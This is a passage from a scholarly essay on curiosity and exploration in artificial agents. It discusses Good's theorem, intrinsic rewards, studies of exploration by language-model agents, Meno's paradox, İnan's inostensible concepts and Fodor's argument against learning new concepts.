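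The theorem assumes that the agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule and then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Looking must not itself reduce the agent's utility or affect how well any of the acts turns out. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to evidence that the agent can't be certain of, such as a digit it glimpses in poor light. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the usual conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the fault in what the proof presupposes. One awkward case is a person who could read the guest list for her own surprise party. Wheeler describes the standard Bayesian answer, which is that learning in such cases involves a hidden loss of utility. This answer saves the theorem, but it also implies that very little information comes without such a loss.

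### Exploring as much as the task warrants

Suppose each pull of C deducts 1 point. The agent should pull once and answer, for an expected net gain of 8 points. If a pull deducts only 0.1 points, the agent should keep pulling until one digit has appeared two more times than the other, which takes about 2.4 pulls on average. If the prize has nothing to do with lever C, the agent shouldn't give up any points to pull it.

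An agent that follows the best plan of this sort throughout its life, given its prior, is called Bayes-optimal. It has no separate incentive to explore, because the value it gives each action already includes what the result would let it do later. The KL agent, by contrast, would pull lever B to learn a digit that earns it nothing. But a Bayes-optimal agent depends heavily on its prior. With a bad enough prior, AIXI never leaves its routine, because it estimates that staying is best.

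Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, explain human curiosity in a similar way, as a means to future rewards. In their model, a person will need to respond to a given thing with probability p, and knows the right response with probability 1 − e^(−h), where h is the number of times she has met it before. Her curiosity is the rate at which another meeting would improve her chances of responding correctly to whatever comes next:

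curiosity = p × e^(−h)

If everything is equally likely to come up, she is most curious about things she has never encountered. If familiar things come up more often, with p proportional to h, she has no curiosity about completely unfamiliar things. Her curiosity then rises with familiarity, peaks when she is 63% confident, and declines. This could explain why curiosity about trivia is highest at moderate confidence, since people usually need the things they encounter often.

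Dubey and Griffiths tested the model on 298 people, who rated 40 trivia questions and could wait ten seconds to see the answer to any of them. They were then quizzed on ten of the questions and earned 8 cents for each correct answer. One group knew that the quiz was more likely to include questions they had felt confident about, and the other knew that the questions would be chosen at random. Dubey and Griffiths report that the relationship between curiosity and confidence differed between the groups as the model predicted. But the answers were worth money, so even an incurious person had a reason to look. The result is therefore better evidence that people adjust what they look up to what they will need than that curiosity is nothing more than this adjustment.

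David Silver and colleagues made the much broader proposal in *Reward Is Enough* (2021) that knowledge, perception, language and other abilities could all develop in an agent that only tries to maximise its reward, if its environment is rich enough to require them. A squirrel that seeks only food, for example, still has to learn where nuts are and how to keep them from other squirrels. Nagel objects to the paper's definition of knowledge as "information that is internal to the agent", which she thinks raises at least as many questions as it answers. The definition leaves open, for instance, whether the information has to be true.

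AlphaZero supports Silver and colleagues' view even under Nagel's stricter definition of knowledge. It started with the rules of chess, an arbitrary ranking of moves and a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A poor ranking might win one game by luck, but it would soon lose to opponents who played slightly differently. Nagel argues that after millions of games, AlphaZero often ranks a move highest because it is the best move, and would do so in similar positions, which meets her test for knowledge.

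Chess suits this kind of learner. The whole board is visible, and a game averages about 40 moves a side, so the agent soon finds out how well it did. AlphaZero's designers also helped it explore by adding random noise to its choice of moves during training, because a learner that always takes the move it currently rates highest may never discover a better one. The noise helped AlphaZero learn, but adding it wasn't a goal and earned no reward.

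### When the reward is too far away

Computing a Bayes-optimal plan is feasible only for tiny problems. With three levers and two digits, each further pull multiplies the number of possible histories by six, so a plan for 20 pulls would have to cover about 3.7 quadrillion histories. The agent can shorten the calculation here by keeping only the counts of 0s and 1s, but most environments can't be summarized so easily. Practical learners therefore mostly wait for a reward and then assign a higher value to the actions that led to it, which works only if rewards arrive often enough.

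Rewards are rare in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to get through a labyrinth of 99 rooms, and the first reward is a key that can be reached only by a precise path along ladders and ropes and over a skull. Nagel cites an estimate that random play gets the key once in 500,000 attempts. An average human scores about 4,700 points. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, plays chess and many Atari games at a superhuman level, but it had not scored any points in this game after a million rounds of training.

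In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda and colleagues reported that an agent with a bonus for unfamiliar screens averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning method without the bonus. An agent could therefore find some of the rewards without the bonus if it had enough attempts. Agent57 later averaged about 9,350.

*Go-Explore* (2019), by Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues, averaged more than 43,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and more than 650,000 when its designers supplied some knowledge of the game. The program kept a list of places it had reached. It returned to one of them, preferring those it had seldom visited, and took random actions from there. It received no reward for learning. The game is therefore good evidence that an agent needs some way to explore before it has scored, but not that it needs knowledge as a goal.

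Games may also make curiosity look more useful than it is elsewhere. Nagel notes that agents rewarded only for curiosity, with no information about the score, often play well, and suggests this is because designers make games to appeal to human curiosity. The interesting things in a game tend to be the ones that advance it. In a warehouse, by contrast, what surprises an agent most may have nothing to do with filling orders.

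Exploring has a further benefit that a game score can miss. If a rat learns a sequence of turns leading to food, a single obstacle can make that route useless. Exploring the maze gives the rat something closer to a map, which, as Nagel points out, it can use from any starting point and for goals not fixed in advance. An ideal planner that foresaw those goals would learn the layout too, but a rat that likes exploring learns it without having to foresee them.

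### The best reward may not be the designer's goal

Satinder Singh and colleagues developed this idea in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). They distinguish the reward an agent learns from, r, from its fitness, which is the standard by which evolution or a designer judges it. Given a learner, a range of environments and a set of possible rewards, the best reward is

r\* = the r whose learners achieve the highest average fitness

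Nothing in this definition requires r\* to be the same as fitness.

In one of their simulations, fitness depended on how much the agent ate, and the food was in boxes that it had to learn to open. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. An agent rewarded only for eating had nothing to learn from during that time. The best scheme the researchers found also gave rewards for opening boxes, so the agent already knew how to open them when food appeared. Nagel draws on this work to explain why natural selection would favour curious animals, since meals are rare and often take a long series of actions to get.

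Good's theorem is consistent with this result. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, from the same year, Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Richard Lewis argued that the benefit comes from the agent's limitations. An agent that planned perfectly would do best with the designer's own goal as its reward. A different reward can do better only if the agent's planning, memory or knowledge is limited, as it is in every real animal and machine.

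The best reward for exploring also depends on the agent's environment. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) simulated agents exploring randomly generated mazes. A typical maze had 100 locations, most of them in four rooms joined by corridors. Some rooms were "sinks", easy to enter from elsewhere and hard to leave, while "sources" had exits to distant parts of the maze. In "stochastic" rooms, an action sometimes took the agent to a random neighbouring location. Each agent started with no knowledge of the layout and sought one of six rewards, including novelty, surprise and information gain.

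Gruaz and colleagues measured how quickly each agent found every location, how accurately it learned the effects of its actions and how evenly it spread its visits. On average across 135 types of maze, agents seeking information gain did best on the first two measures, and agents seeking novelty did best on the third. The rankings changed greatly between mazes. Novelty-seekers were among the best at finding new locations in a maze without branches, but among the worst in one with many branches, because they headed for unvisited places and left side passages untried. Surprise-seekers spent much of their time in the stochastic rooms.

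The researchers then hid an outside reward in the mazes, in three different ways:

| When the reward appeared | What the agent knew | Best single motive, on average |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Nothing about its location | Information gain |
| After 2,000 steps | Its location | Information gain |
| After 2,000 steps | Nothing | Novelty |

In the third test, the information-gain agents had little left to learn about the maze, so their reward had fallen close to zero and they moved almost at random, while the novelty-seeking agents kept circulating through it. Agents given a mix of the two rewards, weighted three to one in favour of information gain, came close to the best result in all three tests.

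The study compared curious agents with one another and with an agent that moved at random. None of the agents planned its exploration to find the hidden reward, so the study doesn't test whether a separate reward for learning beats exploring for the sake of the task. The agents also had perfect memory and planned efficiently, and Gruaz and colleagues leave open how the rankings would change for agents with neither.

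### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model receives a description of its situation, issues a command and receives the result. Developers often train such agents with a reward for finishing tasks. If knowledge came reliably as a by-product, the agents that finish the most tasks should also have the most knowledge of their surroundings.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, tested this with a method they call Task2Quiz. They generated 30 text-based worlds of rooms, keys and containers, and chose 224 tasks that would take an agent through as much of each world as possible. Afterwards they quizzed the agent on where things were, how the rooms connected, which key fitted which lock and whether a box was locked, with 1,967 questions in all. When the agents kept their full history in view, the scores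 were:

| Model | Tasks finished (%) | Quiz answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.75 | 50.23 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.84 | 54.25 |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.16 | 52.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.38 | 58.55 |

The models' ranking on the quiz is almost the reverse of their ranking on the tasks. Qwen3-32B finished half as many tasks as GPT-5.1 but scored highest on the quiz. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 62.52% of the questions about location but only 35.93% of those about properties, such as whether a box was locked, which an agent may have to learn by trying the lid. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents explore too little because their training rewards them for finishing quickly.

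The quiz doesn't fully support that explanation. When an agent has had no chance to see the evidence, the correct response is that the question can't be answered, so the quiz tests whether an agent recognises its own ignorance as well as whether it has learned the layout. An agent that finished few tasks may have seen less and so had more unanswerable questions, which could have helped Qwen3-32B if it was good at admitting ignorance. The results show that finishing tasks is a poor measure of what an agent knows, but they are less direct evidence of a link to exploration.

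In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents explore by putting them into three simulated environments (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game) for up to 100 steps, with no task except to gather useful information. They scored each agent by the percentage of listed places, objects and possible actions it discovered. The small model Qwen3-4B discovered 28.5% on average, but 18.8% after training with a reward for completing tasks. The same training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 22.2% to 12.6%, and in the science environment that model stopped after about 7 steps instead of 63.

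Ye and colleagues then trained the models with the discovery score as a reward, either alone or in alternation with the reward for tasks. Qwen3-4B's average success rates show the effect:

| Training | Tasks completed straight away (%) | Tasks completed after exploring first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 21.2 |
| Tasks only | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| Exploration only | 48.7 | 52.1 |
| Both, alternating | 77.2 | 79.5 |

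Training on exploration alone doubled the success rate, although it never rewarded the model for completing a task. Adding exploration to task training brought a smaller gain of 3.3 points without a separate exploring phase and 6.0 points with one. These gains are useful, but task training still accounts for most of the agent's ability.

The untrained model did worse after exploring than before. Good's theorem rules out such an expected loss for an ideal Bayesian, but a language model can misread its notes or be distracted by them. When Ye and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen3-4B notes made by other models, its performance depended heavily on how well those models had explored. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5, which discovered 89.5% of the listed items, raised its success rate by 8.6 points. Claude Opus 4.5 had not received Ye and colleagues' exploration training, so a stronger model may already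 explore well when asked.

The discovery reward also depends on a list of everything worth finding. The researchers could write one because they had full access to the simulated worlds, but no one could write such a list for a laboratory working on an unsolved problem. Rewards such as information gain don't need the list, which is their main attraction.

### Useful to build in, but is it final?

None of this work settles whether knowledge is a final goal for the agent. The case for a separate reward is that agents with limited powers do better, by someone else's standard, when they explore more than the task seems to require. A designer can get the same benefit without giving the agent a goal of knowing, for example through the noise in AlphaZero's training or Go-Explore's list of places. A designer can also build in such a goal and later remove it. Gruaz and colleagues switched off their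 agents' curiosity when they announced where the hidden reward was, and from then on the agents pursued only that reward.

A change to the lever example shows how an agent would act if knowledge were one of its final goals. Each pull again takes 1 point from the agent's score, and identifying C's favoured digit again earns a prize of 10 points, but the designer adds a bonus of 5 points for each bit of information gained. The agent now pulls lever B, which has no bearing on the prize, because learning its digit earns a bonus of 5 points. It also pulls C a second time, because the 0.211 bits gained are worth 1.06 points, even though this pull can't help it win the prize. An agent that valued knowledge only as a means to the prize would make neither pull.

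Singh and colleagues' box-opening agents behaved like this while the boxes were still empty. It is harder to say the same of the language models, because after training nobody calculates a discovery score for them, and only the habits it produced remain. Ye and colleagues found one such habit in tasks that their agents failed. With exploration training, 7.5% of the agents' actions sought information, compared with 1.0% after task training alone. Those actions might have helped with the task, however, and in the separate exploring phase the agents were following an instruction to explore. Neither result shows whether these agents would sacrifice any part of a task to find something out.

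## How can an agent aim at what it does not yet know?

An agent that would give up part of a task to find something out still needs a way to aim at that knowledge. It can't use the answer as its target, because it doesn't have the answer. Plato raised this problem in the *Meno*, where Meno, a young visitor to Athens, asks Socrates whether virtue can be taught. Socrates replies that he can't say, because he doesn't know at all what virtue is. Meno offers three definitions, Socrates finds fault with each, and Meno complains that Socrates numbs him like an electric ray. When Socrates suggests that they look for the answer together, Meno responds with three questions.

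In Ebrey's (2014) translation in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, Meno first asks how Socrates will search for virtue when he doesn't know at all what it is. Meno then asks which of the things Socrates doesn't know he will propose as the answer. Finally, he asks, if Socrates hits on the right one, "how will you know that this is the thing you didn't know?"

Socrates restates the challenge as a dilemma. Nobody can search for what he knows, because he has no need to, or for what he doesn't know, because he doesn't know what he is searching for.

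Meno's questions raise two difficulties, how to direct the search and how to recognise the answer, and either can occur without the other. Someone who has lost a familiar glove would recognise it but may not know where to look. The reverse happens when someone meets a stranger off a train, knowing where to stand but perhaps not which passenger to greet.

Scholars disagree about whether Socrates's dilemma includes the problem of recognizing what one was looking for. Gail Fine and Dominic Scott think it leaves this out. Ebrey thinks it includes recognition, because people search in order to find things, and a search that could never succeed would be pointless. Shepardson argues that the dilemma was an old puzzle, which Meno was trying to remember and got wrong. On this view the original is unsound, and Meno's version is more interesting because it brings in recognition. Ganeri and Carpenter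 find the problem in classical Indian philosophy as well.

### The geometry lesson

Socrates answers with a doctrine he says he has heard from poets and priests. It holds that the soul is immortal, has been born many times and has already learned everything, and that what people call learning is recollection. To demonstrate this, he calls over one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry.

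Socrates draws a square with sides 2 feet long and an area of 4 square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy says 4 feet. Socrates draws that square, and the boy sees that its area is 16, four times the original. The side must be longer than 2 feet and shorter than 4, so the boy tries 3. That gives an area of 9, which is still too big, and he admits that he doesn't know.

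Socrates goes back to the square with 4-foot sides, which consists of four copies of the original. He draws a diagonal across each copy, cutting it in half, so that the four diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. The tilted square contains four halves of 2 square feet each, or 8 square feet, and the boy concludes that the side they want is the diagonal of the original square. Its length is √8 feet, about 2.83. No whole number or fraction gives exactly 8 when multiplied by itself, so the boy could never have found the length by guessing such numbers.

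Haslanger, in *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, reconstructs the argument Socrates builds on this. The boy didn't know the answer at the start, and nobody told it to him. If he knows it now, he either always had the knowledge or acquired it before this life. Either way, he must have forgotten it and then found it again within himself, which is recollection.

Many readers object that Socrates supplied the answer by drawing the diagonals. Haslanger replies that the boy judged for himself whether each step was right, and that two people who didn't know the answer could have had a similar conversation. A more serious problem, in her view, is that the boy may have acquired the knowledge during the lesson, by reasoning from what he already believed. Recollection may also only push the problem back, because it doesn't explain how the soul first learned geometry, unless the soul always knew it or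 learned it by some means other than inquiry.

The lesson separates the two difficulties. The boy can recognise a wrong answer from the beginning, because he can work out the area of any square Socrates draws. But he lacks a good way of proposing answers, and depends on Socrates for that.

### What does an inquirer need to start with?

Fine and Terence Irwin take "not knowing at all" to mean that the inquirer's mind is blank on the subject. Somebody in that state couldn't identify what to look for. On this reading, the problem is fairly easy to solve, because people can have true beliefs about things they don't know. A householder who correctly believes that someone broke her window on Tuesday afternoon can start by asking the neighbours who was about then, even if her belief doesn't amount to knowledge.

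Scott finds a deeper problem in the question about recognition. The householder will accept whoever fits her starting description as the culprit. If she doesn't know that the description is right, she won't know that it has led her to the right person. So she would already need some knowledge to gain any, and on Scott's reading, recollection provides it.

Ebrey disagrees with both readings. He points out that Socrates has already said he does not know at all what virtue is, simply because he can't define it, although he has plenty of thoughts about it. Ebrey thinks the problem comes from Socrates's own rules. Socrates holds that a definition of virtue must identify the one thing that makes all virtues virtues, and that nobody can know what virtue is like, or know any of its parts, such as justice, before knowing the definition.

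These rules exclude the clues people normally rely on. Ebrey can recognise his lost keys because he knows what keys are. If he knew only that he was looking for his nephew's favourite thing to play with, he might pick it up without realising he had found it. Somebody looking for a definition of virtue is in the same position, and can't first learn anything else about virtue that would help under Socrates's rules.

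Ebrey also doubts that true belief would be enough. Hitting on a true belief about virtue once in fifty years would help an inquirer little if he couldn't tell it from the false ones. Suppose virtue is in fact knowledge, and someone correctly believes that Jeff has both. This doesn't show him that virtue is knowledge, because Jeff might just happen to have both. If he believes that Jeff is virtuous *because* Jeff has knowledge, he has the explanation that, by Socrates's standard, turns a true belief into knowledge. So a true belief that could identify the definition would apparently already be knowledge.

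Scott's version of the problem also affects his solution. As Ebrey notes, an inquirer guided by unconscious knowledge cannot tell that it is knowledge, so she has no more reason to trust it than an ordinary belief. Ebrey suggests that recollection could instead work like seeing a photograph of someone you had forgotten and remembering them directly, without needing further reasons. He accepts that this is partly speculative, because Plato doesn't explain the mechanism. But people sometimes "recognise" strangers, and it is hard to see what would distinguish recollecting a definition from merely finding it familiar.

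Socrates seems to care less about the doctrine than about its effect. He won't insist on the details, but he says he would fight for the view that people are better and less idle if they believe they should search for what they don't know.

An artificial agent's starting beliefs include the hypotheses its designer gives it. The agent at the levers assumes, without knowing, that lever C works like a biased coin. If it does, the agent can find the favoured digit, but if C alternates between 1 and 0, there is no favoured digit to find. This is a practical form of Scott's worry, since nothing in the agent checks the assumption that guides its search. But the assumption only has to be true for the search to succeed, and the agent doesn't have to know that it is, which supports Fine. Whether the result counts as knowledge is a harder question, and by a demanding standard like Socrates's it probably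 doesn't.

### A test without a solution

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought the *Meno* revealed something important about science. In a passage from *The Tacit Dimension* that Rekveld quotes in *more Meno*, he writes that to see a problem is to have an "intimation" of an order that nobody has yet understood. He concludes that if people could state everything they know, they could never recognise a problem or look for its solution. Since they do both, they must know things they can't put into words, which he called tacit knowledge. If his argument works, a computer program whose every rule and hypothesis is written down should be unable to search for an answer.

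Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, rejected the argument in *Discussion* (1976). Polanyi had relied on the premise that if people know what they are looking for, they have no problem left to solve. The philosopher Michael Bradie had already given a counterexample, and Simon argued that the premise was generally false because an inquirer can have a test for solutions without having a solution.

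Suppose a program has to find a whole number, other than 1 and 8,051, that divides 8,051 exactly. It can test any candidate with a single division. The number 79 fails, with a remainder of 72, while 83 passes, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. Before it tried 83, the program knew what it was looking for only in the sense that it had the test. It still had to search for the number, and the test let it recognize the number when it got there. Socrates's dilemma works only if knowing the test and knowing the number always go together.

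The test doesn't determine where to look, however. A program that tries the prime numbers in order reaches 83 on its 23rd division. A cleverer program looks for a square number that exceeds 8,051 by another square. The first square above 8,051 is 8,100, or 90², and the difference is 49, or 7². Therefore

8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97

and this program succeeds at its first attempt. Both programs can check the answer in the same way, but one of them is far better at proposing it.

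Polanyi's argument from the *Meno* was supposed to show that nobody could search at all without tacit knowledge, and even a slow, mechanical search through the primes refutes that. He could reply that scientists rarely try candidates in order and need hunches to find the promising ones. That may well be true, but tacit knowledge would then explain why some people search so well, which is a weaker claim than the one he argued for.

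Simon's reply is most convincing when the test is quick and conclusive. A single pull of lever C doesn't settle which digit it favours. The designer could tell the agent to accept an answer once its probability passes 99%, which happens when one digit has appeared three more times than the other. The probability is then 729/730, so the agent will accept the wrong digit about once in 730 searches, provided that C really is a biased coin. But there is no agreed test for a definition of virtue. The thesis *Meno's paradox and the possibility of inquiry* distinguishes two challenges in the *Meno*, one that depends on Socrates's strict requirements for knowing and one about whether inquiry is possible in general. Simon answers the general challenge well, but he doesn't show how anyone could meet Socrates's requirements.

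### Referring to the unknown

The factoring program can apply its test because it has a description of its target, "a number that divides 8,051". In *The Philosophy of Curiosity*, the philosopher İlhan İnan (2012) builds a theory of curiosity around descriptions of this sort. He links people's awareness of their own ignorance to their ability to construct terms for things they don't know. He calls a concept *inostensible* if it is a concept of something a person knows they don't know, such as "whoever broke the window". The householder can combine concepts she already has, of windows, people and breaking, to think about the culprit before she has any idea who it is. When she finds out, the concept becomes ostensible for her.

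İnan's paper *Inostensible Reference and Conceptual Curiosity* extends such concepts beyond individual people and things to general terms, so a doctor can wonder about whatever illness her patient has. Yiğit's *Stop and Smell the Roses* describes two ways in which a whole proposition can also be inostensible. The householder may not know whether the culprit threw a stone. Or she may find the stone on her carpet and know that the culprit threw it, but still not know who the culprit was.

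The description specifies whom the search is for and often suggests where to look, since whoever broke the window was probably near it at the time. It may also refer to no one, for example if hail broke the glass. Šuster (2016), in *Curiosity about Curiosity*, objects that İnan's account mainly fits searches for a particular object and leaves out other kinds of curiosity, such as the wish to understand something. The householder might know who broke her window, and even be able to state the reason, without understanding why anyone would do it.

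İnan's theory resembles the view that curiosity has a question as its content, but it ties curiosity more closely to language. He argues that animals, and children too young to speak, have only an instinct to explore. The lever example suggests that something simpler than language may be enough for an agent to aim at a particular unknown. The agent's program can contain a variable for "the digit lever C favours", with a probability for each value. The ordinary KL agent would pull lever B first, because it has more to learn there. If the designer rewards only information about the digit that C favours, pulling B earns no reward, so the agent pulls C first. The variable does roughly the job of an inostensible concept, although the agent has no words and no thought about its own ignorance.

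### Five properties and a bookshop

Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, turned İnan's idea into a requirement for machines. They are interested in specific curiosity, the wish to know some particular thing, and they want a curious machine to have five properties:

- *Directedness towards inostensible referents*: once curious, the machine acts to find the particular thing it knows it doesn't know.
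- *Cessation when satisfied*: its curiosity about that thing ends when it has the answer.
- *Voluntary exposure*: it seeks out situations that will make it curious.
- *Transience*: its curiosity also ends if something else takes its attention.
- *Coherent long-term learning*: over time, it favours questions connected with what it already knows.

The running example is a reader who loves mystery novels. She becomes curious when she reads about a splash of dark fluid on a white wall. On the next page, a waiter says that two clergymen threw soup at the wall, and her curiosity is satisfied. She doesn't want to reread the waiter's remark, but she goes back to the bookshop because it reliably supplies new mysteries. She learns to value the place that makes her curious, which is different from the place that satisfies her curiosity.

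Ady and colleagues argue that intrinsic rewards usually blur this difference. An agent receives a novelty bonus only after it reaches a new place, and the bonus then encourages it to return, even though the place is no longer new. This criticism is fair for agents that learn from such bonuses by trial and error, but it applies less to the KL agent, which plans ahead.

To show how the properties could work together, Ady and colleagues built an agent with the first three. It lives in a grid of 11 by 11 squares and can stay where it is or move left, right, straight up or diagonally up. When it goes off the top, it returns to the middle of the bottom row. Each time it lands on the central square, which represents the bookshop, a separate part of the program picks one of nine squares near the top as the target of the agent's curiosity. The agent then calculates a temporary value for every square,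 which is more negative the further the square is from the target, and moves towards higher values until it reaches the target. The program then deletes the target and the temporary values.

The agent also has a lasting value V for each square, which guides it when it isn't curious. These values all start at zero, and the grid contains no outside reward. When the agent moves from square x to square x′, V(x) changes by

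0.01 × [0.9 V(x′) − V(x) − V_curious(x)]

where V_curious is the temporary value. Suppose V_curious is −3 and the lasting values are still zero. V(x) then rises by 0.01 × 3 = 0.03. The agent therefore learns to like squares where it has been curious and still far from its target. The bookshop square, where every search begins, benefits most, while the targets gain almost nothing.

In 30 trials of 5,000 steps, the agent did learn to head for the bookshop. It valued that square above all others, and the value of the target squares stayed close to zero. The researchers then removed or altered one part of the design at a time:

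| Change | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| No directedness | Settled into arbitrary loops and reached 1.2 targets per trial on average |
| No cessation | Went to its first target and stayed there for the rest of the trial |
| No voluntary exposure | Went straight to each target but otherwise wandered at random, reaching 54.2 targets on average |
| A positive reward at the target, instead of a penalty everywhere else | Behaved much as before |

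The agent without voluntary exposure still reached far fewer targets than the complete agent. The last row is relevant to the dispute over whether curiosity is a kind of deprivation. Ady and colleagues included the penalty because many psychologists think curiosity is unpleasant, but a pleasant version directed the agent almost equally well, so an observer who saw only the agent's movements would have trouble telling the two versions apart.

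The design showed a weakness in a wider grid, where the agent no longer returned to a fixed square after going off the top. In one trial it visited the bookshop only twice. It had passed through another region on its way to a target, learned to value that region and then lingered there.

The experiment is a limited answer to Meno, as its designers largely acknowledge. They call the part of the program that picks the target "oracle-like" because it signals both that the agent is curious and where the answer is. They also gave the agent a perfect map. The agent therefore never has to work out where to look or judge whether it has found the right thing, and reaching the target does nothing except end the search. Directedness and cessation come from the rules the designers wrote. The agent's preference for the bookshop is more interesting because the agent learned it from experience.

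### Questions an agent can't frame

An agent with a test and a description can search for the answer to a question it can already frame, but it may lack the concepts to frame the question it needs. If lever C alternates, a good question would be whether each digit depends on the one before it. An agent whose only two hypotheses concern a biased coin can't represent that question, so it won't consider the order of the 1s and 0s, however many it collects.

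General concepts can help to some extent. A doctor who had never heard of bacteria could still wonder about "whatever causes this fever", and sometimes that phrase would refer to a bacterium. But she couldn't propose a bacterium as the answer, just as Meno's slave couldn't find √8 by trying fractions. She therefore needs candidates to test as well as a concept of the unknown thing.

An agent can sometimes frame new questions by recombining concepts it already has. IMAGINE, a system that Colas and colleagues built in 2020, generates new goals by combining parts of language, and Ady and colleagues suggest that a machine might generate inostensible concepts in a similar way. Acquiring a concept that existing ones cannot express is a separate problem for any learner, and a much harder one than recombining concepts such as "window" and "broke".

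A thermostat has none of these difficulties, because somebody has already set its target. A hungry rat may have to search hard for food, but only the means of reaching its setpoint are unknown. By contrast, a program searching for a factor of 8,051 has a condition to satisfy, but its target is the unknown number itself.

A defender of the homeostatic view could turn the condition into a setpoint. This works quite well in the geometry lesson, where the target is an area of 8 and the boy's guesses of 16 and 9 get closer to it. For the factoring program, the setpoint would be a remainder of zero. But 7 leaves a remainder of 1 and 79 leaves a remainder of 72, although 79 is much closer to the factor 83. The remainder shows whether the program has finished, but a low remainder doesn't mean that it is getting closer to a factor.

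Ady and colleagues' agent is more like the thermostat than it first appears. While it is curious, it has a fixed target square and a measure of its distance from that square, both of which come from outside. The main difference from a homeostatic agent is that it looks for another target when the first one disappears. In a real inquiry, nobody can supply the location of the answer. And where the agent can't frame the question, as with the alternating lever, its designer can't set the missing answer as a target, because the agent has no way to represent it.

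## Does a machine learner discover, or only choose among ideas it already had?

The agent at the levers can't discover that lever C alternates, because neither of its hypotheses concerns the order of the digits. Its designer could add one that does, but the agent would then only be choosing among three hypotheses instead of two. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that all learning is a choice among ideas the learner already has, and that nobody, human or machine, has ever learned a new concept. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) trace three versions of his argument, from 1975, 1981 and 2008.

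### Fodor's argument

Psychologists often study how people learn concepts by inventing a word. They show people various shapes, tell them which ones are "daxes", and wait until they can label new shapes correctly. Suppose a dax is anything small or red. Fodor's reasoning about such a learner goes like this:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about it and testing them against evidence.
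2. The correct hypothesis here is that a dax is anything small or red.
3. To test that hypothesis, the learner has to think it, so the learner must already be able to think of things as small or red.
4. The evidence therefore shows the learner that "dax" goes with this concept, but it doesn't supply the concept.

Fodor insisted on step 1 because he thought learning requires evidence. A blow to the head might give somebody a new concept, but the blow is not evidence for anything, so he would not have called that learning. Machine-learning researchers often start from the same premise. Aslanides, for example, describes machine learning as "a process of automated hypothesis generation and testing".

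The learner can build the concept of a dax from "small", "red" and "or". A primitive concept has no such parts, so any hypothesis about its content would have to use the concept itself. Fodor concluded in 1975 that learning can never increase what a mind can express, just as no program written in Python lets Python express something it couldn't before. In 1981 he added that nearly all single-word concepts are primitive, since attempts to define everyday words had almost always failed. "Carburetor" would then be innate, meaning that experience can trigger the concept but no one can learn it from evidence. He admitted in the same essay, "I am not convinced myself." By 2008 he had extended the argument to concepts with parts, reasoning that anyone who can think of something as green or triangular already has the concept "green or triangular".

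Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have prepared people for every concept that later societies would need. His objection makes the argument's conclusion hard to believe but, as Rule and Piantadosi point out, doesn't identify the faulty step. The argument also applies to neural networks, because a designer who chooses a network's architecture also fixes the possible settings of its connections, and training picks one of them.

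### Earning a reward for learning nothing

Bayesian learning has the structure Fodor described, because Bayes' rule only rescales the probabilities of hypotheses the learner already has. Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, compares belief to a fixed mass that evidence moves from one hypothesis to another. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the learner observes, and leaving a hypothesis out altogether has the same effect.

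Suppose lever C alternates and the agent considers only the two biased coins. If its reward is the KL divergence, the first four pulls go like this:

| Pull | Digit | Probability that C favours 1s, after the pull | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.737 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.531 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.737 |

The agent earns 1.268 bits every two pulls. After 1,000 pulls it has earned 634 bits, although it started with only 1 bit of uncertainty about C and its beliefs are back where they began. This is consistent with the proof that the agent can't expect to earn more than its initial uncertainty, because that expectation uses the agent's own probabilities. Under those probabilities, even 20 alternating digits have a chance of only about 1 in 29 billion.

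If the designer rewards the fall in entropy instead, the gains and losses cancel, but the agent keeps pulling because it always expects a gain.

The agent also predicts worse than somebody who knows nothing about lever C and treats it as a fair coin. After each 1, the agent gives another 1 a probability of 0.82, but another 1 never follows. It gives each pair of digits a probability of 0.09, while that person would give the pair 0.25.

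A tiny prior on alternation would have prevented this. Suppose the agent starts by giving alternation one chance in a million. If C alternates, each pair of digits is certain under that hypothesis, so each pair multiplies the odds of alternation against the two coins by about 11. After 14 pulls, or seven pairs, the probability of alternation is about 95%.

### Starting with every idea

A designer could try to avoid zero priors by including every hypothesis. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner that considers every computer program and favours short ones, as Orseau's agents do. If the shortest program for alternation were 20 bits longer than the programs for the two coins, alternation would start with about a millionth of their probability, and 14 pulls would again be enough.

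Leike and Hutter write that Solomonoff's learner converges on the correct predictions whenever a computable process generates the data. If somebody who already knew the process would make E errors on average, the learner makes E plus a number that grows no faster than √E.

Solomonoff's learner never gets a new idea, because it has every computable idea from the start. It is an extreme case of the mind that Fodor described. Leike and Hutter prove that no computer can run it. Given any predictor that a computer can run, a second program can run that predictor before printing each digit to get its probability for a 1. If the probability is more than one half, the program prints a 0, and otherwise it prints a 1. The predictor never gives more than an even chance to the digit that comes up, although a program only slightly longer than the predictor generates the whole series. Solomonoff's learner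 would learn to predict any such series, so it can't be one of these predictors.

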